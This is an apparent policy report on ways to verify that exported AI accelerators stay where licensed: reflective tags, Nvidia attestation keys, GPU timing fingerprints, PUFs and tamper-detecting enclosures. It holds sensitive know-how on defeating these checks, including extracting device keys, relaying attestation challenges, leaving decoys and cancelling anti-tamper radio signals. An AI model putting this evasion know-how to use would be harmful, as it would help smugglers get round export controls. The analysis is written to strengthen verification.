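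Merkle and colleagues also tested whether the tags would stick to circuit boards and microchips. A good tag sticks to the surface more strongly than it holds together, so it crumbles when somebody tries to lift it. Samples of a new epoxy mixture on circuit board broke within the tag material rather than at the surface. Heat may be a bigger obstacle, because the plastic in the older mixture begins to soften at around 50°C and an accelerator under load can run hotter than that. The group measured the older mixture's adhesion at up to 71°C, but a tag on a package would also have to hold every flake at its original angle through years of heating and cooling.

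The standard reader clips onto a frame around the tag. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a handheld one that works from about 10 centimetres away. Genuine readings of two tags scored between 8 and 36 per cent, against a pass mark of 5 per cent that the researchers admit is arbitrary. To allow for an unsteady hand, the reader accepts flakes that are up to 6 degrees off, compared with 1.7 degrees for the clip-on version. The group roughly estimates that sharper pictures more than make up for the looser tolerance. A handheld reader would suit tags on server cases, where it could save a lot of time, but to read a tag on a chip package it would still have to be inside the server.

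### Features that are already there

Tolk considers a feature of the object itself the most secure identity, because there is nothing to peel off. Hill and colleagues assessed a scanner that used ultrasound to record the random internal structure of missile casings. On samples of fibreglass and epoxy, the usual materials of a circuit board, it very rarely confused one spot with another. But it rejected genuine readings more often than they wanted, because the operator had to put the scanner back in almost exactly the same place. It was also unknown whether the signature would stay the same for years. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) reports a later blind test in which the laboratory had to identify one item among five from its ultrasonic signature. The laboratory expressed high confidence in the method, but five items is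 a very small test for a scheme that would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of boards.

Cameras can do something similar with surfaces. Alitheon's *Enhancing DoW Operational Efficiency*, a sales document aimed at the US military, describes a system that recognises objects, including computer boards, by tiny variations in their surfaces, without an added mark. It calls the identification "irrefutable", a claim that only independent testing could support. If Bauder was right that any surface can be copied, an image of the surface protects better against moving a tag than against forging one. The manufacturer would also have to photograph a part of the accelerator that doesn't change in use. The top of the package is a poor choice because technicians clean it and apply fresh thermal paste whenever they refit the cooling.

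### What the arms-control work concluded

Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and every legal missile carries one of 100 tags. An inspector who finds one untagged missile has found a violation without counting the others. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, describe this as turning a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. They repeat nine requirements from earlier work by the physicists Steve Fetter and Richard Garwin. Nobody should be able to copy a tag, spoof it or move it to another item without detection. The tag should also not reveal where weapons are in real time or interfere with normal operations. It might reasonably cost a few per cent of the price of the item. For a $280,000 server, 2 per cent is $5,600, which would pay for a good tag and perhaps some of the inspections.

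A state that breaks a missile limit wants an extra missile to look legal, whereas a front company with too few accelerators wants a dummy to look real. This difference matters because some tags for weapons are not attached to them. Sandia proposed one, the Buddy Tag, because weapon owners may refuse to let anyone attach a tag to a warhead, for reasons of safety or secrecy. The owner keeps the tag near the warhead and must produce one tag per warhead at a surprise inspection, where motion sensors show whether somebody has just rushed a tag in from another site. This catches an owner with more warheads than tags, but a front company with more tags than accelerators could show the spare tags with convincing dummies, so a tag for accelerators has to stay attached.

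Mobile missiles come in canisters, and inspectors would probably have to tag the canister. DeLand and colleagues warn that this allows a shell game unless seals or other measures rule out dummies and empty containers. A tagged server case has the same weakness. *Templating as a Chain of Custody Tool for Arms Control*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggests recording a combined signature of the container and its contents, for example an acoustic or electromagnetic one. In principle, a server with missing accelerators would then give the wrong reading even if the case were genuine. Anyone proposing such a scheme would have to show that ordinary repairs would not also cause a wrong reading.

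The number of items also affected what the researchers recommended. START covered relatively few weapons, each of great strategic value. For tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe, Hill and colleagues concluded that tagging a large share of those in operational units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. They favoured tracking manufacturers' serial numbers when armies destroyed or converted equipment, and tagging only combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Accelerators are much closer in number to tanks than to strategic missiles. When the tagging team ranked 25 criteria for a treaty tag, uniqueness came first and low cost came last, an order that would be hard to defend for hundreds of thousands of chips. Even for missiles, the reflective particle tag fell short of its developers' hopes. The Pentagon stopped its development in April 1991 and later archived the ten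 prototype reading systems.

### Who handles the reader

The inspector has to trust the reader's output, and the host has to trust that the reader is safe and isn't collecting secrets. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call the inspector's check authentication and the host's check certification. The two conflict because certification gives the host access to the equipment, and so a chance to tamper with it. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who supplied their own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling them with an inspector present, and it stored them between uses.

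Vavrek and colleagues regard authentication as an open problem. They propose running the equipment through a secret series of random settings before the host receives it, then repeating the series afterwards to see whether the results have changed. In their experiments with a gamma-ray detector, this revealed both kinds of tampering they tried. The UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme* instead requires both sides to approve all equipment against an agreed specification.

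*Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, an earlier paper by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, mentions arrangements in which the host applies and reads the seal while the inspector watches, because the host does not want the inspector to touch the item. A data centre has weaker grounds for such a demand than a warhead store. BIS could require, as a licence condition, that inspectors bring their own reader and take it away again. Operators would still have fair objections to a stranger using a camera close to customers' machines, and some would offer to read the tags themselves and send in the pictures. BIS should be wary of that offer, since the company under suspicion would then be producing the evidence.

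### Readable or attached

No placement makes a passive tag both easy to read and hard to separate from the chip. An inspector can scan a label on the outside of the case in seconds, but a smuggler can remove every accelerator and leave the label behind. A tag on the module is harder to separate from the chip, but the inspector has to open the server to see it, and a smuggler can still move the chip package to another board.

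A mark on the package would nearly always stay with the die, but it is very hard to inspect in a working machine. Many new AI servers are liquid-cooled, with a cold plate (a metal block with coolant running through it) pressed against the package. To see the mark, a technician has to shut the server down and remove the plate. Afterwards, the technician has to refit the plate with fresh thermal material and check for leaks. The owner loses computing time, and the inspector may be blamed for anything that breaks. An owner might accept this for a few servers, but probably not for thousands at every visit.

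Package marks are more practical when somebody already has the machine open, such as during final assembly or a major repair, or after customs officers have seized it. They could complement ordinary labels on the cases, which would still be useful for routine inventory. Hill and colleagues recommended such layers because making an adversary defeat two devices is well worth the extra cost. But an inspector at a closed, running server could still read only the outer label. To check the die without opening the server, the inspector needs an identity that the chip can transmit while it runs, such as a device key or an electronic fingerprint.

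## Giving a chip an identity it can prove electronically

A device key is an identity tag inside the die, so nobody can peel it off, and an inspector can read it without lifting a cold plate. Nvidia already builds such keys into its data-centre accelerators, but for confidential computing rather than export control. Confidential computing lets customers process private data on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read it. Before sending data, the customer wants proof that the accelerator is genuine. An export official wants much the same proof, but from an owner who may be trying much harder to cheat.

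### How a chip signs an answer

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, without revealing the key.

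Nvidia publishes only part of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest by observing an H100 as it started up and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents and driver code. In outline, attestation works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret device key into fuses on the die. Every chip has a different key, which nobody can change afterwards and which only one security processor inside the chip can read.
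2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second pair of keys, and uses the device key to certify them.
4. A verifier, such as a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce.
5. The chip returns a report on its firmware and settings that includes the nonce, signed with the second private key.
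6. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature and the certificates.

The nonce prevents the owner from recording one good answer, shipping the chip abroad and replaying the recording for years.

The certificates form a chain of five. The device key authenticates the key that signed the report, Nvidia's certificates authenticate the device key, and a root certificate at the top authenticates them. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because someone who controlled the server's software could otherwise supply a false root certificate and false certificates beneath it. The verifier also checks with Nvidia whether any certificate has been withdrawn. Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists three possible responses: good, revoked and unknown. In the documentation's example, the response is valid for one day.

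Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns about a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells as an accelerator. The verifier gets separate results for the nonce, the signature and the status of the certificates, as well as the hardware model and a unique identifier. A regulator would look up that identifier in a registry.

The verifier also compares up to 64 measurements of the chip's firmware and settings with reference values from Nvidia. A chip that nobody has tampered with can fail this comparison. On some accelerators of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, technicians can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel to keep the rest of the chip usable. Nvidia warns that this repair changes the measurements and that attestation may then fail with certain driver versions. For export controls, a chip's identity should therefore be assessed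 separately from its measurements. A chip with a valid signature and a mismatched measurement is still the chip in the registry, and it may only need a newer driver.

### What a valid answer proves

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware. Strictly, a valid answer proves only that the responder could use a particular private key after the verifier sent the nonce. If nobody has copied the key, the answer came from one particular die.

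An electronic identity is a great improvement on a sticker. If a workshop moves the chip package to another board, the key goes with it. The dummies allegedly staged for Super Micro's auditors could not have produced a valid signature, however convincing their labels were.

But attestation cannot serve as a seal, because the signature will be just as valid after somebody has opened the case and moved its contents. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia designed the system for owners who may detach accelerators, reattach them or remove them from the server. Customers need attestation to keep working after ordinary maintenance.

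A signature also doesn't reveal where the chip is. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) make this point in *5G CATS* about identity schemes in general, including fingerprints and physically unclonable functions (PUFs). The challenge and the answer travel over a network, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could pass the challenge on to an accelerator in Shenzhen undetected unless the verifier also times the reply. The certificate identifies the chip but not the customer, so a regulator still needs the registry.

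Revoking a diverted chip's certificate does not necessarily stop the chip from working. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares remote attestation with the system that blocks stolen mobile phones. A phone needs a network to make calls, and the network can refuse to register a phone whose identification number is on a list of stolen ones. An accelerator, however, can compute without contacting Nvidia. Nvidia's instructions require the user to mark an accelerator as ready for work after attestation, but only in confidential-computing mode, so a buyer in China who leaves that mode off can ignore a revoked certificate. Revocation would be more useful for warning an honest second-hand buyer, who has a reason to check.

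The verifier also depends heavily on Nvidia, which certifies the keys, answers the revocation queries and supplies the reference values. Even Intel's service for verifying machines that contain Nvidia accelerators may not avoid this, because it forwards the accelerator's evidence to Nvidia and returns an error if Nvidia's service is unavailable. BIS would therefore be relying on the company that sold the chips, though it could reduce that dependence by keeping its own registry of device identifiers, filled in at the factory.

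Something close to routine attestation of whole data centres already exists. Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can check the integrity of an operator's accelerators daily or on demand. But it is voluntary and relies on a program that the operator installs and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove. The service monitors Hopper accelerators but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That leaves out the H100s and H200s, the Hopper chips that appear in so many smuggling cases, although other Nvidia software can attest them.

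### When the opponent owns the chip

Confidential computing has to withstand a cloud provider that tampers with software or taps the connections between components, but not a well-equipped laboratory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats the feature addresses and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. Gu and colleagues give an example of a sophisticated attack, which is opening the package to probe its internal connections. They add that dense layers of packaging make this difficult and that an attempt is likely to destroy the chip.

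Other manufacturers take a similar position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledges that researchers with physical access to a server compromised the secrecy of the server's encrypted data, but it plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

A cloud customer may find this exclusion reasonable, since a large provider is unlikely to take its own accelerators apart to spy on one tenant. The exclusion matters more for export controls, because a front company holds the chip and may have months to work on it. If the company could copy the key, it could leave a decoy to answer the challenges while the real accelerator ran in another country. James Petrie told AI Frontiers in 2025 that the key is very small and difficult to remove because it is on the die itself. Extracting it would take highly specialised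 tools, but that might not deter a sufficiently motivated opponent.

The smuggling margin estimated earlier is $17,500 to $35,000 per chip in a server with eight accelerators, which roughly indicates what a smuggler might spend on each chip. The smuggler would have to extract a separate key from each one, and every failure could ruin an accelerator worth more than the margin. Key extraction is therefore probably unprofitable for an ordinary smuggler at present, though neither Nvidia nor Gu and colleagues estimate its cost. A state that wanted to use the chips itself would not need to make a profit. A software flaw that exposed keys without damaging chips could also make extraction profitable, because a smuggler could exploit it at scale.

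Some proposals assume this problem is solved. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a radio and a security circuit inside the accelerator's package so that a regulator could check its location, but they assume that the package resists tampering.

### Recognising a chip by its manufacturing differences

The proposed alternative is a hardware fingerprint. No two chips come out of the factory exactly alike, and some of the differences affect how quickly parts of the chip work. A program can identify the chip by measuring these differences, so the chip doesn't have to store a secret that someone could steal.

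The idea began as a warning about privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could time small drawing tasks on a computer's graphics chip and use the results to distinguish machines with identical hardware and software. The researchers also tried the method on more than 2,500 devices belonging to volunteers, but these had 1,605 different graphics configurations, so this part of the study did not test whether the method could pick one chip out of thousands of the same model.

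Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, apply the idea to accelerators. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the race. Over many rounds, these numbers form the fingerprint. A starting number called a seed determines which part of each unit competes and how long it waits before joining. Different seeds therefore produce different fingerprints from the same chip.

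To compare two fingerprints, x and y, the verifier adds up the differences between their entries:

d(x, y) = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|

If three units finish in places 3, 1 and 2 on one run and 2, 1 and 3 on the next, the distance between the runs is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Real fingerprints are much longer. Two runs on the same chip should be closer together than runs on different chips, though a chip occasionally produces an unusual result.

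Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each check.

| Method | Correct chip identified | 95 per cent confidence interval |
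|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A random guess would have been right about 4 per cent of the time, so this is a strong result for a first attempt. However, a perfect score over 480 runs is still compatible with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. The runs also used the same 24 accelerators repeatedly, so they provide little evidence of how often a much larger group would contain two with similar fingerprints.

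### What a fingerprint has to withstand

If every check used the same fingerprint, the owner could record it once and send it again from anywhere. Tee and Happel therefore want each check to use a different, unpredictable seed, drawn from so many possibilities that nobody could try them all beforehand. In a further test on eight accelerators, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

This makes registration time-consuming. At eight runs per seed, the factory would spend about 23 seconds recording each future challenge. A weekly check for five years would need 260 challenges, or about 1.7 hours of measurement per chip before sale. That may be acceptable for a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but somebody would also have to keep the unused seeds secret throughout the five years.

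The running time must also be steady if the verifier wants to use the delay to judge distance. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that a kilometre of optical fibre adds about 10 microseconds to a round trip. A variation of one per cent in a 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, which could hide about 2,900 kilometres of fibre. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could use the time saved to hide distance too. Tee and Happel report the average running time but not how much it varied.

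The hardest requirement is that nobody should be able to produce the right fingerprint in time without the actual chip. Tee and Happel have not shown that their method meets this requirement, and they say that showing it would take repeated attempts to break the method, preferably with inside knowledge of how the chips work. They developed their program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of why the units finish in a particular order, so it is hard to be confident that a well-funded opponent couldn't learn to predict the results.

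They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an opponent who has beaten the known ones must still worry about others. That could help, but the factory has to record a chip's responses to each program before the chip is sold. A program invented in 2028 could not identify an accelerator sold in 2027 unless someone registered the accelerator again, and the owner might present a different chip for registration.

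It is also unclear how long a fingerprint lasts. Tee and Happel did not establish whether it would survive transport, temperature changes, repeated restarts and years of wear, all of which an accelerator will go through even if nobody tampers with it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports somewhat encouraging results from a different method, which measures how long each processing unit takes to reach various parts of the memory. Over six hours at full load, a very short time compared with an accelerator's working life, the pattern on one RTX 5090 hardly changed, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles in an access time of around 350.

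Alpay and Alpay also report telling two chips apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of processing units. They acknowledge that this comparison cannot show whether the method distinguishes two chips of the same model, and point to earlier studies on that question.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a fingerprint, based on tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic, that identifies the chip's model but not the individual chip. Such a test could still expose a cheap graphics card passed off as an H200, but it would not detect that a real H200 had been borrowed to stand in for another.

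### Checking a chip and searching for one

An inspector can compare a chip's fingerprint with a single record to check the chip's claimed identity, or with the records of all registered chips to find out which one it is. The second task is much harder.

Suppose that any two different chips have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching by accident. (The rate is purely illustrative, as nobody has measured it for accelerators.) If p is that chance and N is the number of records searched, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

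1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Records compared | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 24 | 0.0024 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, a program that looks almost perfect among 24 chips would produce about ten false matches in a search of 100,000. The right chip might still be the closest match, but the inspector couldn't assume so. If the inspector instead checks only the record for the claimed chip, the risk of accepting a wrong one stays at 1 in 10,000, even with 100,000 chips in the registry.

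More measurements would help with searching. If a second seed also had a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, independently of the first, only 1 in 100 million wrong chips would match on both. About 1 in 1,000 searches among 100,000 chips would then produce a false match. The two rates may not be independent, though, because two chips that behave alike on one seed may well behave alike on another. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of chips would require more fingerprints.

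Their experiment was an easy search because every chip they tested was among the 24 on record. A program that looks for the closest match will always find one, even for a chip that is not on record. Given a twenty-fifth H200, the program would have identified it as the registered chip it most resembled. An inspector shown a borrowed accelerator needs to know that it matches none of the registered chips, or at least that it is not the one claimed. That requires a maximum distance for a match, with measured rates of false acceptance and false rejection, and Tee and Happel do not report any.

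For most export checks, a one-to-one comparison is enough, because the owner has already said which chips should be there. Searching the registry is useful when the owner's account is missing or false, for example when customs officers seize accelerators without their original labels. Even then, it would be simpler to switch the chip on and read its certificate. A signature doesn't get less reliable as the registry grows, because an accidental match between device keys is too unlikely to worry about.

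Using fingerprints alongside keys looks better than using them as a replacement, which is how Tee and Happel present them. The key would identify the chip, so its fingerprint would need to be compared with only one record. A smuggler who had copied the key would still have to imitate the hardware. The fingerprint's errors would also matter less, since a chip that failed once could run the test again.

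### How unclonable is a PUF?

A PUF also identifies a chip by its manufacturing differences, but the designer builds it into the hardware for that purpose. In an arbiter PUF, for example, an electrical signal travels along two paths designed to be identical. Laor and colleagues, who took inspiration from this design, explain that small variations in the wires and transistors make the delays differ from one chip to the next. The circuit outputs a 0 or a 1 depending on which signal arrives first, and a new input, called a challenge, changes the paths.

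Unlike a software fingerprint, a PUF of this kind has to be designed into the chip from the beginning, so it can't help with accelerators already sold. But the designer can choose a structure that is easier to measure reliably. The PUF can also go in a cover around the chip, as Petrie and Aarne propose.

Being "physically unclonable" is only part of what a regulator needs from a circuit. It may be practically impossible to build a second circuit with the same microscopic variations, but an impostor needs only the correct answers, which could come from software that predicts how the real circuit would respond.

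A large number of possible challenges does not by itself make a PUF secure. A simple arbiter PUF with 64 stages, and two possible routes through each, accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, or about 18 billion billion. But all its answers depend on the delays in those stages, which a few hundred numbers can describe. The answers are therefore related, and someone who has seen enough of them may be able to predict others.

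Designers can also use a PUF to produce a device key, which the chip re-creates each time it starts instead of storing it in fuses. This leaves less for an attacker to find when the power is off. But the key has to exist in the circuit while the chip uses it, and anyone who managed to read it there could copy it without cloning the PUF.

Experiments that tell chips apart show that the variations exist and that a program can measure them, but not that a determined opponent would fail to imitate them. Before relying on a PUF, BIS should ask who has tried to predict its responses or extract its key, how much access they had and how long they spent.

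### Chips that are switched off

These keys, fingerprints and PUF circuits all need a running chip. An accelerator in a crate cannot sign a message, so they are of limited use while smugglers are moving it. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs officers found in October, for example, could not have sent an alert while boxed up.

The owner can also choose when a chip stops responding. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing need not prevent attacks that cut the power or the network connection, and Alpay and Alpay concede that an owner can refuse to run their test. A chip that stops responding may have gone to China, but it may also have lost power, have a broken fan or be a spare in storage.

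A regulator would have to let operators keep some chips offline without explanation, and smugglers could exploit this. If an operator with 10,000 accelerators could have 2 per cent of them offline, 200 chips could be missing. At eight to a server and $280,000 per server, that is 25 servers worth $7 million. BIS could require operators to switch on a random selection of the offline chips within a few days, and to keep the rest under passive seals.

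## Enclosures that show or react to being opened

An enclosure could serve as both a device key and a seal, identifying the chips inside it and showing whether anyone has opened it. If the factory records which eight accelerators it put in a case, and nobody can open the case without leaving evidence or destroying a key, an inspector who finds the case intact has good reason to believe it still holds the same eight.

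This would have made the fraud alleged at Company-1 much harder, because somebody would have had to counterfeit the enclosures as well as move the stickers. But an enclosure only detects being opened, and a sealed server works as well in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur. Smugglers allegedly moved much of the hardware in the public cases as complete servers. An enclosure can help to expose a decoy and protect the keys that remote checks rely on, but it can't stop smugglers from moving the real server.

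### Hardware security modules and FIPS 140

For decades, manufacturers have built secure enclosures around hardware security modules, which are small computers that store cryptographic keys for customers such as banks and cloud providers. FIPS 140, the US government standard for such devices, has four levels.

| Level | What the physical protection must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond the use of ordinary production-grade parts |
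| 2 | Show signs of tampering, through seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | Also detect the opening of a cover or door, and erase the secret keys |
| 4 | Detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys at once, and withstand abnormal voltage and temperature |

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a product at each of the top two levels. Amazon's key-management module, at level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card at level 4, sits inside a mesh of fine conductors and has voltage and temperature sensors. A switch detects a lifted cover, but a mesh should also detect a hole in the wall.

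A certified product has met the standard's requirements but may still be vulnerable to attack. In early 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an attack had succeeded against an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne could not tell how well the four would resist a state, partly because manufacturers publish little about how their protections work.

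The standard is also meant to protect secrets, so a level 4 module has done its job once its keys are erased, even if a thief takes working circuit boards. That suits a bank, whose keys are worth far more than the module, but an accelerator smuggler wants the hardware itself.

Most certified modules are much smaller than an AI server. One exception is the ENFORCER SRX1, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes as the first cloud-ready server certified at level 4. The page is a software company's marketing copy about a business partner, but it suggests that a protected boundary can be as large as a server.

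### Three kinds of enclosure

The simplest design is a strong case that somebody inspects. Petrie and Aarne would adapt the seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring, and they note that data centres usually have cameras already. They estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and that deployment could happen in one to three years. They would like outsiders to attack the design first. They also want repair procedures that stop people from using a technician's visit as cover for tampering.

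Such a case needs no battery and cannot destroy anything by accident. But for accelerators already in use, someone trustworthy would have to check the contents before closing the case.

A cover with sensors responds to tampering before anyone inspects it. Typically, a fine conductive track winds through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting or displacing the track changes the reading, and the circuit erases the keys within milliseconds. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling a single part. They also suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that somebody investigates if the signals stop.

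An enclosure that erases a key when opened would require a change to Nvidia's current design, which burns the device key permanently into the die. The enclosure would need a second key, stored in memory it can erase, and inspectors would have to ask for a signature made with that key. If a chip could still sign with its factory key but not with the erasable one, it would be genuine hardware from an opened case.

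The third design does away with the stored key. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues proposed a cover whose own electrical properties generate the key, an application of the physically unclonable functions (PUFs) described earlier. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a workshop report that Immler co-wrote, explain how this could work for AI hardware:

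1. A circuit measures tiny manufacturing variations in the finished cover and derives a key from them.
2. The machine uses the key to encrypt information that it will need later, and does not store the key.
3. When the power comes on, the circuit measures the cover again. An undamaged cover yields the same key, which unlocks the information.
4. While the machine runs, the circuit monitors the cover and wipes the key and the unlocked information if anything changes.

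The cover needs no battery to protect the machine while it is switched off in a crate. If somebody drills into the cover in transit, the machine will fail to recover its key the next time it starts. An ordinary PUF inside a chip would not detect the drilling, because it measures the chip and not the box around it.

Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so the cover still needs the active monitoring in step 4. They add that, as with any PUF, the key is exposed while the machine uses it. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the circuits that handle the key without first destroying the PUF.

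### Radio waves inside the case

Meshes are expensive, hard to extend to a whole server, and impossible to reseal once opened for a repair. To monitor a large metal case more cheaply, Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside and measured how radio signals travelled between them. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so adding an object or removing a part changes the received signal.

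The group compared each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. If a is the strength of the signal at one frequency in the reference and b is its strength now, the difference is

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The value d is 0 if the strength has not changed, 0.2 if it has doubled and about 0.8 if it has grown tenfold. The system averages d over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

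A robot simulated break-ins by lowering metal needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was at least 16 millimetres inside. The system was much less sensitive close to the walls, where the radio field is weak.

The group then spent ten days testing a working 19-inch Dell server, with its fans running and its processor load swinging between zero and full every few hours. The needles were thicker this time, at 1 millimetre, and went 40 millimetres deep. After learning to ignore the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than $5 each.

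These are good results for a prototype, but they somewhat overstate how well it works. All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and the group says the rest would need more antennas. The group set the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm in the data it had collected, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence of how many there would be in five years of use. It did not test the prototype in the cold, heat, humidity and knocks of shipping.

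For export control, the system may not need to be so sensitive. Opening the lid disturbs the signal more than a needle does, and removing eight accelerators with their cooling hardware presumably would too. A system that only had to detect missing accelerators could use a higher threshold, which would reduce false alarms. It would still have to detect needles if the enclosure also had to stop someone from probing the circuits for a key.

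Four years later, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, for which they added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer's case. The system can change how radio waves travel inside the case by switching the reflectors between two states.

One aim was to use less of the radio spectrum, since a device that transmits across 7 gigahertz may break radio regulations. With the full 7 gigahertz, the system missed none of the 250 needle positions. With only 20 megahertz and the reflectors in one fixed setting, it missed 77 per cent. Choosing better settings for the reflectors recovered much of the loss, and it also helped with interference from a fan:

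| Using 20 megahertz | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings, fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings, fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised setting, fan on, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

The reflectors also make it harder to fool the system with a false radio signal. An attacker might transmit a signal to cancel the disturbance a needle causes, but predicting that disturbance requires knowing the reflectors' current setting, which the system can keep secret and change. In a simulation based on real measurements, fewer than 10 per cent of such attempts went undetected at the most favourable frequencies. Still, the system misses nearly a quarter of needles in ordinary use, so it is not yet good enough to protect a key.

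### How much hardware to enclose

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are the most developed proposal for enclosing AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out, and could sign statements about how the owner had used the accelerator. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence for the accelerator to run. Export control needs only a small part of this, but the whole design depends on nobody being able to get at the two chips.

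An enclosure around a single chip exposes the least to an attacker. Getting through it would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and modify circuits at microscopic scale. The enclosure also protects the chip from early in the supply chain. However, the manufacturer has to design it in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the protection.

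A tray or rack enclosure could be ready sooner, because it can follow standard dimensions and designing it takes less knowledge of the particular accelerator. But it has more surface to protect, and one successful break-in exposes everything inside. At the margins estimated earlier, a smuggler could afford to spend at most $17,500 to $35,000 on defeating an enclosure around one chip, but $140,000 to $280,000 on one around eight.

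Petrie and Aarne favour using both an inner and an outer enclosure, with the outer one keeping tools away from the inner one. For export control alone, a server-sized enclosure seems most practical. Exporters already sell servers as units, inspectors can count them, and a registry could list each one with the keys of its eight accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the whole flexHEG system could add 1 to 2 per cent to costs without being a significant burden, or 5 per cent if regulations required it. For a $280,000 server, that is $2,800 to $5,600, or $14,000 at 5 per cent.

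### Work under way in 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a finished enclosure of this kind on a current AI accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates flexHEG as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness grades, meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption, but it belongs to the monitoring part of the proposal.

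At least one company, the start-up TamperSec, is developing enclosures to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. The post sought engineers to design and prototype the hardware, so it is stronger evidence of the company's plans than of a working product.

Demand may come first from AI companies that want to protect their models from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around the most sensitive systems, and for accelerators that protect a model even when someone attacks the hardware. The shielding is meant to contain radio emissions, so it would not by itself show that someone had opened a rack.

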